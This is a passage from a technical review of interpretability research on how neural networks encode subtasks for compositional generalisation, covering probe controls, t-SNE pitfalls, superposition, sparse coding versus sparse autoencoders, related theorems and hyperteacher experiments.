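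A probe can also detect the answer, or another by-product of the task, instead of the operation. One check is to shuffle the labels among examples that share the property the probe may be detecting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will correct an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and measured how much better the real probes did than probes trained on the shuffled labels.

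The same idea would suit latent codes. One could shuffle the subtask labels among examples with the same output and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. The second probe should do about as well as the original if the original detected only the output, and much worse if it detected the operation.

### Clusters in a plot

Plots, usually made with t-SNE, are another common form of evidence. Schug and colleagues used t-SNE to show that codes for the same rule group together. The method gives each pair of points a similarity based on their distance, then arranges the points on a page so that the similarities roughly match. Sufficiently well-separated clusters are guaranteed to appear as clusters in the plot. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that clean clusters in a plot don't imply well-separated clusters in the data.

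The reason is that t-SNE gives the same results if one adds a constant to every squared distance. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, or distances of about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters have almost disappeared, yet t-SNE produces exactly the same plots. Bergam and colleagues also constructed examples in which adding a single point destroyed the clusters in the plot.

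Adding the same constant to every distance between points doesn't change which points are nearest to which. So a t-SNE plot with neat clusters of rules is some evidence that neighbouring codes tend to share a rule, but it doesn't show how far apart the rules are or whether a later layer could easily distinguish them.

### Codes that a linear probe misses

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a network represents three concepts as directions in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. One concept is active at a time, with a strength between 1 and 3, and the network's activity is that concept's direction multiplied by its strength.

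A linear probe can detect the first concept. If the activity is $(x_1, x_2)$, then $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 1 when the first concept is active, and zero or negative otherwise. No linear probe can detect the middle concept. The first concept at strength 3 gives the point (3, 0), and the third at strength 3 gives (0, 3). A probe for the middle concept must score both points below its threshold. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so the midpoint (1.5, 1.5) also falls below the threshold. But the network produces (1.5, 1.5) when the middle concept is active at strength 2.12, so the probe misses it.

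Comparing directions solves the problem. Multiply the activity by each of the three directions and choose the largest result:

| Activity | 0° | 45° | 90° | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.12 | 0 | first |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.5 | middle |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2.12 | 3 | third |

This rule is right at every strength, and its largest result equals the strength. But if all strengths and concepts are equally common, the best linear regression for the strength of the middle concept has an R² of only 0.46. The activity determines the concept exactly, yet someone who saw that R² might conclude that the network represents it poorly.

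A single classifier that scores all three concepts and picks the highest can use the successful rule, so the failure affects only separate yes-or-no probes and regressions. If two concepts can be active together, even comparing scores fails. The first and third concepts at strength 1.5 each also produce (1.5, 1.5), so a decoder has to assume which explanation is more plausible.

The example is a case of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activity is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover the strengths. They proved that the second requires many more dimensions. With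 $m$ possible concepts and at most $k$ active at once, the number of dimensions that guarantees recovery of every combination grows roughly as

$$k \log \frac{m}{k} \quad \text{(any decoder)}, \qquad k^2 \log m \quad \text{(linear probes)}.$$

Formulas of this kind suggest that, ignoring unknown constants, the best nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to decode a million concepts with 100 active at a time, and linear probes need about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions.

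These figures are for the worst case. Vompa showed that if the directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log m$ is very probably enough for linear probes to read any given combination. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on artificial data with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 concepts active at a time. But the training and test data had the same distribution, and held-out combinations may be harder. Christmas and December usually occur together, so similar directions for the two help a probe on ordinary text but could mislead it on Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

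Superposition is probably a minor problem for residual-stream probes in small experiments, because a residual stream has room for six subtasks without overlap. Schug and colleagues' attention codes have less room. The fuzzy-logic network had 16 terms but only eight scores per layer, so the directions for the terms would have to overlap, and their classifiers may understate how much the codes specify.

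Linear probes can also fail for other reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes that predict which answer the language model DeepSeek-R1 will give to multiple-choice questions. The linear probe was right 31.9% of the time. A probe with its own attention step was right 88.0% of the time, but only 28.2% when trained on random labels, so it was using information that the linear probe had missed. It may well have done better because it could combine information across tokens.

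### Decoding combinations that the decoder has never seen

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested decoding methods on new combinations under superposition. In their main experiments they generated the activity artificially, so they knew the true concepts. They picked a few concepts, drew a strength between 0 and 1 for each, and added up the corresponding directions in a space with fewer dimensions than concepts. The decoder had to predict whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with partners from the first half of the list in training, and only with partners from the second half in the test. The training data also included the second-half partners, but never together with concept 1.

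The smallest version has three concepts in a plane. The decoder trains on concepts 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3 together, and the test pairs 1 with 3. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others. Exactly one straight line separates the training data perfectly, and a probe based on it answers "above 0.5" when this score is positive:

$$\text{score} = 2z_1 - z_3 - 1$$

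Here $z_1$ and $z_3$ are the strengths of concepts 1 and 3. The term $-z_3$ causes no errors in training, because concept 3 is absent whenever concept 1 is active, and the score is correctly negative when concept 1 is absent. The term does cause errors on the new pair. For example, when $z_1 = 0.7$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the score is −0.2 and the probe wrongly answers "no". Barin Pacela and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy on the new pair, which gives 75% for these angles, down from 100% in training. In every error, the probe misses a strong concept 1.

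The activity still contains the right answer. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of concepts, so a decoder given the directions can identify the active pair and solve for the two strengths.

Sparse coding extends this idea to many concepts. It needs a dictionary $W$, which lists the concept directions, and searches for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

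The first term measures how badly the code reproduces the activity $y$. The second adds up the absolute strengths and so favours explanations with few concepts. At the point (1.5, 1.5) in the earlier example, one concept at strength 2.12 gives a smaller sum than two at 1.5 each. The search takes a hundred or more small steps and starts over for each input, so it doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

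A sparse autoencoder is a faster alternative. It consists of a dictionary and an encoder, a small network that produces the code in one pass. The two are trained together to reproduce the activity from a code with few active entries. The encoder stays fixed after training and may depend on which combinations were in the training data.

#### The accuracy lost

Given the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. In a second experiment, with 100 concepts, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, sparse coding reached 88% and the linear probe 68%. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe and did worse in the second experiment. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn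 a good dictionary and fell behind the linear probe.

A simple example shows how a fixed encoder can cause such losses. Barin Pacela and colleagues gave the autoencoder for the three-concept case an extra layer of 256 units. It recovered the strengths almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it assigned every point from the new pair to one of the training pairs. Its training had not discouraged this, because no training point came from the third sector.

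In the larger experiments, the autoencoders' dictionaries seem to be a bigger problem than their encoders. The researchers kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with the step-by-step search. The correlation with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Most of the autoencoders' directions were wrong. The exception was Top-K, an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of active entries. With 100 concepts, it learned good directions and, using its own encoder, did well on new combinations.

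It remains unclear how much the encoder contributes to the failures. In the abstract of the conference version, Barin Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to the encoder and state that the search helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the fuller text, they call the dictionary the bottleneck, although one appendix again describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder. The evidence is firmer for the linear probe, where the geometry alone explains the loss.

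They also compared the methods on real language models, using eight text-classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |

The differences are small, and none of the datasets holds out combinations of concepts. These results therefore show that sparse coding is practical on real activity, but they don't show that it handles new combinations better.

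In experiments on latent codes, a linear probe's success on held-out pairs is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. Overlapping directions make it harder to decode the subtasks on those pairs, so a probe that does so has passed a more difficult test. Failure could mean that the network lacks a reusable code, or that the probe picked up a coincidental pattern in the training pairs, like the $-z_3$ above.

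### Finding subtasks without a list

A probe needs labels, so someone must list the subtasks before training it. This is easy when the researchers built the tasks, but no complete list exists for a language model. The network may also divide the work differently from the list, as when one of Schug and colleagues' networks used nearly the same code for addition and subtraction. Separate probes for the two rules might both score well by detecting small differences, and nobody would notice the shared operation.

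Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding need no labels. They produce a dictionary of directions, and people or language models then work out what each one stands for. This could reveal subtasks that nobody had thought of, but current autoencoders often find the wrong directions even when the right ones exist. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the best autoencoder had an F1 of about 0.88, well below the linear probes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions, so they could easily miss a rarely used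 subtask.

Korznikov and colleagues then extended the untrained baseline to autoencoders on real language models by freezing parts of each autoencoder at random values and training the rest. The partly frozen autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90) on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model describes the features and scores the descriptions. They did equally well on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A plausible interpretation of a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit.

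Some operations also don't correspond to a single direction. A network that rotates images by any angle might represent the angle as a position on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activity built from circles, spheres and other shapes. It reports that the autoencoders capture the space each shape occupies only within a certain range of sparsity settings.

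Some conditions also make a dictionary essentially unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the data contain every combination of features, any equally economical alternative to the true dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. Experiments on compositional generalisation deliberately break this condition by withholding combinations. A researcher could also fit the dictionary to activity from the held-out combinations, since this requires no labels. But the method would then have seen those combinations, so finding the familiar subtasks in them would be weaker evidence that the code had carried over from training.

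## What theory says a generalising network must contain

A decoding experiment can find a readable code in one network, but it can't show that every network that generalises must have one. Several theorems address this claim. Some derive properties of the code from good performance, while others concern whether a well-structured code is enough for good performance. Their assumptions differ a great deal, and most concern something simpler than a transformer that works out a task from examples.

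### From correct answers to a decodable task

Redhardt and colleagues proved the most direct result, for a model that receives an input $x$ and a description of the task, such as an instruction or a set of worked examples. The theorem assumes that, for some small number $\delta$, the model is right with probability greater than $1-\delta$ on a random task and input. It also assumes that any two tasks give the same answer on less than a fraction $1-2\sqrt{\delta}$ of inputs. Under these assumptions, some decoder can recover the subtasks from the description with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\delta}$.

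For $\delta = 0.01$, if the model is right more than 99% of the time and any two tasks agree on less than 80% of inputs, decoding succeeds at least 90% of the time.

The proof excludes tasks on which the model is less than 90% accurate. These make up less than 10% of cases, because otherwise they alone would push the overall error rate to 1%. If two of the remaining tasks had the same description, the model would receive the same information for both and give the same answers. Those answers would be correct for each task on at least 90% of inputs, and so for both tasks on at least 80%. The two tasks would then agree on at least 80% of inputs, which the second assumption rules out. Each remaining task therefore has a different description, so a look-up table from descriptions to tasks can serve as the decoder.

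This decoder uses only the task description, not the network. If an instruction names A and D, anyone can decode the subtasks from it without a model, so the theorem adds nothing. Redhardt and colleagues mostly study descriptions that identify the task in this way. The theorem tells us more when the description might be ambiguous, such as a few worked examples that could fit two different tasks. High accuracy then implies that the examples nearly always identify the task, though this is still a fact about the description rather than the network.

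The argument extends to hidden activity in a network that turns the description into a vector before the input arrives and does not use the description again, as a hypernetwork does with its code. Two tasks with the same vector would get the same answers, so the same proof shows that the vector must nearly always identify the task. An ordinary network processes the description and the input together, so its last layer might contain only the answer, and a single answer seldom reveals the whole task.

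The theorem also does not guarantee that a linear probe would work. A description that numbered the 15 pairs in Kobayashi and colleagues' grid from 1 to 15 would satisfy it. The look-up table also needs an entry for every task, so a probe fitted to the training combinations is not guaranteed to work on the others. The theorem does not distinguish between training and held-out combinations. A model that had memorised every task separately, like the second of Evans's two speakers, would meet its assumptions as well as one that composed them.

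Redhardt and colleagues' success with linear probes on hidden layers supports a much stronger claim, but that evidence is empirical and not part of this proof.

### A compact solution exists

A second theorem by the same researchers concerns the size of network that composition requires. The tasks come from a hypernetwork like the one behind the grid, with $M$ subtasks:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m x\Big)$$

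ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ is a fixed output matrix. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary feedforward network, given $z$ and $x$, can reproduce these tasks to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of neurons that grows as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M.$$

They proved it by constructing the network. Its first layer mixes the matrices $\Theta_m$ in the proportions given by $z$, which takes only weighted sums. The network must then multiply the mixed weights by the input. A ReLU network can't multiply two numbers directly, but it can get there through squares:

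$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

For 0.3 and 0.8, this gives (1.21 − 0.25)/4 = 0.24. The network approximates the squares with short straight segments. If $n$ equal segments cover the range from 0 to 1, the error is at most $1/(4n^2)$, so 50 segments are accurate to within 0.0001. Because the mixing comes first, the number of multiplications doesn't depend on the number of subtasks.

A network that stored every combination separately would grow much faster than the constructed network. With three subtasks per task, going from 16 subtasks to 32 would at most roughly double the size of the constructed network, but it would raise the number of combinations nearly ninefold, from 560 to 4,960.

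The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. Many settings of the weights may fit the training combinations equally well but give different answers on AD. Redhardt and colleagues leave open when training is guaranteed to reach a good setting. They cite evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions, and suggest that the compositional solution becomes far simpler than memorising as the number of combinations grows. This is plausible for large families of tasks, but memorising only 12 training pairs, as in the grid, takes little capacity.

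The construction also receives $z$ as input, so it covers task execution but not task inference. It does suggest why a linear code would be useful. If a hidden layer holds the subtasks in a linearly readable form, the next layer can start mixing immediately. Redhardt and colleagues propose that networks given other descriptions first convert them into such a form. The theorem is compatible with this but doesn't require it, since another solution could use a different code.

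### Training data that leave the answer open

Even an ideal learner will fail if the training data fit two different answers. The subtasks therefore must not split into groups that no training task combines. This condition holds if the training set is connected, meaning that any two tasks in it are joined by a chain of tasks, each sharing a subtask with the next.

Redhardt and colleagues use an example from Schug and colleagues' earlier work on hypernetworks to show that connection is necessary. In that example, two different hypernetworks agree on every training task. A small invented case shows how this can happen. The input is fixed, and each subtask contributes two numbers. A task adds its subtasks' contributions, replaces negative results with zero, and then adds the two resulting numbers. The second version of the world below differs from the first only in that D and E have their two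 numbers swapped.

| Subtask | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| D | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| E | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

| Task | Answer in version 1 | Answer in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 2 |
| DE | 3 | 3 |
| AD | 2 | 0 |
| AE | 3 | 2 |

The swap has no effect on DE, because the final step adds the two numbers and their order doesn't matter. It does affect AD, because D's numbers line up differently with A's. Training on AB and DE therefore doesn't determine whether the answer to AD is 2 or 0. Adding a training task that connects the groups, such as AE, would rule out one of the versions.

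Even a network whose code represents A and D clearly would have no basis for choosing between the two answers. Failure on a disconnected split is therefore not evidence against the network or its code. Kobayashi and colleagues' grid is connected, so something else must explain why their standard transformer failed on the held-out pairs.

### The geometry that linear readouts need

None of these results determines what form a code should take. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives a specific form from three requirements. The paper is about image encoders and concepts such as shape and colour, but its proof involves only vectors and linear classifiers, so one can also apply it to hidden activity labelled by subtask. The main difference is that the theorem assigns a single vector to each combination,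 whereas a network's activity on AD also varies with the input.

Suppose there are $k$ concepts, each on or off, giving $2^k$ combinations. A researcher keeps the vectors fixed and trains one linear classifier per concept on some of the combinations. The first requirement, divisibility, is that every combination of classifier answers occurs somewhere in the space. The second, transferability, is that classifiers trained on any permitted training set classify all the combinations correctly. The third, stability, is that retraining on another permitted set leaves the classifiers' probabilities unchanged.

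The theorem covers two definitions of a permitted set. One allows any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half of them. The other allows any set consisting of one combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both definitions allow any three of the four combinations.

If all three requirements hold and gradient descent trains the classifiers with the usual loss, then the vector for each combination $c$ must be a sum with one part per concept:

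$$v_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

This is additive structure. Switching a concept on must also move the vector at right angles to the movement for every other concept:

$$(u_{i,\text{on}} - u_{i,\text{off}}) \perp (u_{j,\text{on}} - u_{j,\text{off}}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

#### Four points

An example with two concepts shows what goes wrong without additive structure.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Vector $(x, y)$ |
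|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0) |
| on | off | (1, 0) |
| off | on | (0, 1) |
| on | on | (0.4, 1.2) |

We can train a probe for concept 1 on the first three points. When a line can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that is the vertical line $x = 0.5$. The fourth point has $x = 0.4$, so the probe wrongly classifies it as "off".

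A probe trained on all four points classifies them all correctly using the line $2x + y = 1.5$. The two "off" points give 0 and 1 on the left-hand side, and both "on" points give 2. A linear probe can therefore read concept 1 on all four combinations, but a probe trained without the fourth can't read it there. Training and testing on all four combinations would not reveal this problem.

Additive structure would have prevented this failure. Switching on concept 1 moves (0, 0) one unit right to (1, 0). If the structure were additive, the same step from (0, 1) would lead to (1, 1), which is on the correct side of the first probe's line.

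A probe can also fail when the concepts' directions are not at right angles. Suppose that switching on concept 1 still adds (1, 0), but switching on concept 2 adds (0.6, 1). The four vectors are then (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 1) and (1.6, 1), which are still additive. A probe for concept 1 that trains on all but the last point classifies that point correctly. If it trains on all but (0.6, 1), the best line is again $x = 0.5$, and the probe wrongly classifies the missing point as "on". Its success therefore depends on which combination the researcher leaves out.

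#### Why the proof works

The proof uses the training sets made up of one combination and its neighbours. In such a set, each concept has one value that occurs only once. The widest-gap line must have at least one point from each class on the edge of the gap, so that lone example must be there. Every combination is the lone example in some permitted set. Stability means that the line is the same for all these sets, so every combination must lie exactly on one of the gap's two edges. A classifier's score for concept 1 can therefore take only two values, whatever the values of the other concepts.

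The widest gap between the two classes lies in the direction of the shortest path between them. Uselis and colleagues show that this path must run between two combinations that differ only in the concept being classified. Switching that concept on therefore always adds the same vector, which gives additive structure. Switching any other concept leaves the score unchanged, so its vector must be at right angles to the classified concept's vector.

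They also proved the converse. If the vectors are additive and the movements are at right angles, classifiers trained on any permitted set will be right about every combination, and every permitted set will produce the same classifiers. For any concept, the combinations form $2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ only in that concept. A set with $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half the total, must therefore contain both members of at least one pair, and that pair is enough to determine the correct line.

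#### How much depends on stability

The conclusion is exact only because stability is such a demanding requirement. If the fourth point in the first example were at (0.9, 1.1), the vectors would not be additive, but a probe for either concept, trained on any three of the points, would still read the remaining one correctly. The lines would shift slightly between training sets, which violates stability but causes no errors. Reliable transfer to new combinations therefore requires only approximately additive structure.

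Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and constructed examples without it. In some of these, linear classifiers label every combination correctly, but sums of one part per concept explain as little as 32% of the variation in the vectors. The pretrained vision models they measured have only partly additive structure.

The theorem also uses "compositional generalisation" in a narrower sense than correct performance on new tasks. It means that linear classifiers generalise to new combinations while the encoder stays fixed. For research on latent codes, the result is therefore mainly about probes. If probes transfer stably from many different sets of training combinations to all the rest, the activity must be additive. The theorem doesn't rule out a network that performs AD correctly without a linear readout of A or D, using later layers that can process a more tangled code.

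#### The number of dimensions

Divisibility alone requires the vectors to have at least $k$ dimensions for $k$ concepts. For example, three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three on-or-off concepts have eight combinations, so at least one combination would have no region. The minimum doesn't rise if each concept has more than two values, because a concept's values can lie one after another along a single direction.

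This bound is compatible with superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions, because it assumes that every combination of concepts can occur, including all of them at once, whereas superposition relies on only a few being active at a time. For example, linear classifiers could not have read all 65,536 combinations of Schug and colleagues' 16 fuzzy-logic terms from the eight attention scores in one layer. But the bound doesn't apply to a restricted set of combinations, such as the 120 that contain exactly two terms.

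### Good representations and wrong answers

A well-structured code may still not be enough to solve a task. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, assumed good representations and asked which tasks a simple learner could generalise on using them. In their representations, the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

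The learner is a kernel model, which keeps its representation fixed and trains only a linear readout. The representation can include the output of a very wide network with random weights, so the readout may have access to combinations of components as well as individual components. One reason to study kernel models is that some wide networks behave much like them even when all the networks' weights are trained.

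For an input with two components, Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the model's output on the training data has the form

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

The last term can give each pair its own value, so the model can fit any training data. For a pair that never occurred in training, the last term drops out and only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$ remains. With more components, the model can also use values for smaller combinations that did occur in training, but it can only add these values.

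This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose six items belong to two hidden classes, with A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. The model must give a positive output if two items are in the same class and a negative one if they are not. Consider four new pairs:

$$\begin{aligned} f_1(A) + f_2(B) &> 0, & f_1(D) + f_2(E) &> 0, \\ f_1(A) + f_2(E) &< 0, & f_1(D) + f_2(B) &< 0. \end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top row gives a positive total, and adding the two in the bottom row gives a negative one. But both totals contain the same four numbers, so the model can't get all four pairs right. A person could work out the classes from other pairs, since A matching C and C matching B implies that A matches B. Even if the identity of each item can be read perfectly from the representation, the model still fails because it can't combine the items as the task requires.

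The same kind of model can succeed when the task is to say which of two ordered items ranks higher. It can give each item a value and subtract the second value from the first, which is a sum of the permitted kind.

#### Failures on solvable tasks

Kernel models can also fail on tasks that a sum could solve. In one such task, each component has a hidden value and the answer is the sum of the two values. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of $p$ chosen values. If the values are centred on zero, the model's answer to a new pair is the true answer multiplied by

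$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each component by itself. It equals 0.5 if the representation encodes nothing else, and is lower if it also encodes the specific pair. For $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, the factor is two thirds, so the model answers 4 instead of 6 when the components have values 4 and 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The model stores part of each training answer in the term for the specific pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. Training on more combinations reduces the leak.

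The other failure comes from a shortcut. In this task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer, and each feature belongs to class 1 or class 2. The hardest split leaves out every case where the first feature is in class 2 and the second is in class 1.

| Classes of the two features | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | training |
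| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | training |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | training |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 | test |

Ignoring the features and answering "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 would be right for two thirds of the training cases but none of the test cases. Kernel models got either all or none of the held-out cases right, depending on how strongly their representations encoded the context, its combinations with single features, and all three components together. A random network's depth and type of nonlinearity could be enough to change the result.

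Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained several kinds of deep image network on picture versions of both tasks. The networks' sums for new pairs were too close to zero, as the formula predicts. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance on the hardest split but better than chance on the easier ones. The theory therefore describes some failures of networks that learn their own representations, although the researchers did not derive numerical bounds for such networks.

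The stricter limit, on tasks like matching hidden classes, is less certain to carry over to deep networks, because the experiments with them used tasks that a sum can solve. The researchers also expect that other ways of learning could overcome it. Their theorem shows that a good representation is insufficient for one kind of learner, so other networks with such a representation might still succeed.

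### Recovering modules from reasoning traces

All these theorems assume a known list of components. Nobody has a complete list for a language model that solves problems in several written steps, so it is unclear whether the data determine what the reusable parts are. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the data do determine them.

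They assume that a hidden hierarchy of choices produces each written solution. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting an expression into an equation. Others select a routing mechanism, which determines the earlier result that the next step uses. Their first theorem gives conditions under which the distribution of solutions for each problem determines the hidden choices and the connections between them, except for the labels given to the choices.

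One condition is that different choices lead to different written steps. After $2(x+3) = 14$, a solver who divides first writes $x + 3 = 7$, and one who expands first writes $2x + 6 = 14$, so the next line reveals the choice. Another condition is that each context allows only a few sensible choices. When adding 58 and 67, a solver who has reached 8 + 7 = 15 must next write 5 and carry 1. If any choice could follow any other, it would be much harder to infer the hidden structure from the written steps.

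Their second theorem guarantees that familiar modules will fit together on a new problem if training included a compatible example of every direct connection between modules that the problem requires. Suppose a new problem needs A followed by B followed by D. If each step depends only on the one before, it may be enough to have seen A lead into B in one problem and B lead into D in another. If A must connect directly to D and never did so in training, the theorem offers no guarantee. It therefore applies more readily to new arrangements of familiar connections than to a held-out pair like AD in the grid, where the connection itself may be new.

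The conditions also suggest why the kind of training matters. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. If each problem comes with one standard solution, the same skills always appear together, and the data may fit several ways of dividing a solution into parts. This resembles the problem with disconnected training tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones, which can add solutions missing from the examples.

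Kong and colleagues show when reinforcing successful attempts helps. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include a certain step, and those attempts succeed 50% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. About 22% of the successful attempts then include the step, so reinforcing them makes the step more common. If the model never tries the step, it produces no successful attempts with that step to reinforce.

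They tested these ideas on string-editing problems built from 24 skills and 10 routing mechanisms. Every model first learned to imitate three-step solutions, and the test used new four-step combinations. Accuracy was 4.8% after imitation alone, 14.8% after adding reinforcement learning on single skills, and 42.6% after adding reinforcement learning on three-step problems instead. This fits the second theorem, since only problems with several steps give the model practice at connecting skills.

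The theorems establish what one could infer from unlimited data about the solutions, but not that a trained network makes the same inference or stores each module as a separate vector. The string-editing results are accuracies, so they don't show how the networks represent the skills.

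## Whether readable codes and generalisation rise and fall together

If latent codes allow networks to handle new combinations, then networks with more readable codes should generalise better. Researchers have tested this by scoring many networks, or many tasks, on both readability and generalisation. The two scores usually rise and fall together, but the reason is less clear.

### The hyperteacher

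Redhardt and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. Their tasks come from a hyperteacher, a hypernetwork like the one used for Kobayashi and colleagues' grid. It mixes a few random weight matrices, one per subtask, in amounts between 0.5 and 1, and the mixture becomes the hidden layer of a small network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. A second network, the student, has to learn these functions given the input numbers and a description of the task. The student is an ordinary feedforward network, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units.

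The description determines how hard it is for the student to identify the subtasks. Redhardt and colleagues tried six kinds of description on tasks that combine up to three of 16 subtasks. They trained linear probes on the training tasks to predict the amount of each subtask, one from the description and another from the student's third hidden layer, then scored the probes on held-out tasks. The last column below gives the student's own score on held-out tasks. All scores are R².

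| Description | What the student receives | Probe on description | Probe on third layer | Student on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The amounts themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal | The amounts after a fixed random rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Language | A written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | The amounts after a nonlinear but reversible scrambling | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
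| Interval shuffle | The amounts after a reordering of intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Few-shot | Example inputs with their outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The interval shuffle cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal pieces and rearranges them. With four pieces, if the third moves to the front, an amount of 0.6 becomes 0.1. This loses no information, but larger amounts no longer always have larger codes, which makes the amounts difficult for a linear probe to read.

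The last three rows are the most informative, because the subtasks are much easier to read from the third layer than from the description. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, where the student chooses moves in a grid world to earn a reward that combines several preferences. When they scrambled the description, the subtasks were easier to read from the second layer than from the first, which suggests that the first layer partly unscrambled it.

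The third-layer scores are good evidence that the probe can identify which subtasks are present, but weak evidence that it can recover their amounts. If the six possible amounts were equally common, a probe that correctly identified the three subtasks present out of 16 but always predicted 0.75 for their amounts would still have an R² of about 0.94, and most of the scores are close to this value. The students must encode the amounts in some form, because they reproduce the outputs of held-out tasks almost exactly.

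The students' ranking by decoding score doesn't match their ranking by generalisation either. Students given examples had the lowest decoding score, 0.90, but generalised slightly better than students given the output of the invertible network. However, all six kinds of student generalised well, so the table can't show what happens to the code when generalisation fails.

### More tasks and larger students

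To find out, Redhardt and colleagues deliberately produced students that fail. In one experiment, they combined three to seven of eight subtasks per task and held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks. In another, they varied the width and depth of the students for each of the six descriptions. Training on more tasks improved generalisation. Making the students larger also improved it, given enough data, even though a larger network has more room to memorise.

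The researchers then plotted each student's generalisation against its decoding score and fitted a straight line. R², used here for a third purpose, measures how closely the points follow that line.

| What varied | R² of the line, hyperteacher | R² of the line, grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks held out | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Size of the student | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.87 to 1.00 |

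These fits are very close, although the reported p-values imply that each hyperteacher line for student size passes through only about seven points.

Students given the identity description receive the true amounts as part of their input, so a perfect code is available from the start. A linear probe could still read the amounts from deeper layers in the students that generalised, but not in those that failed. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that access to a well-separated description of the task is not enough for generalisation.

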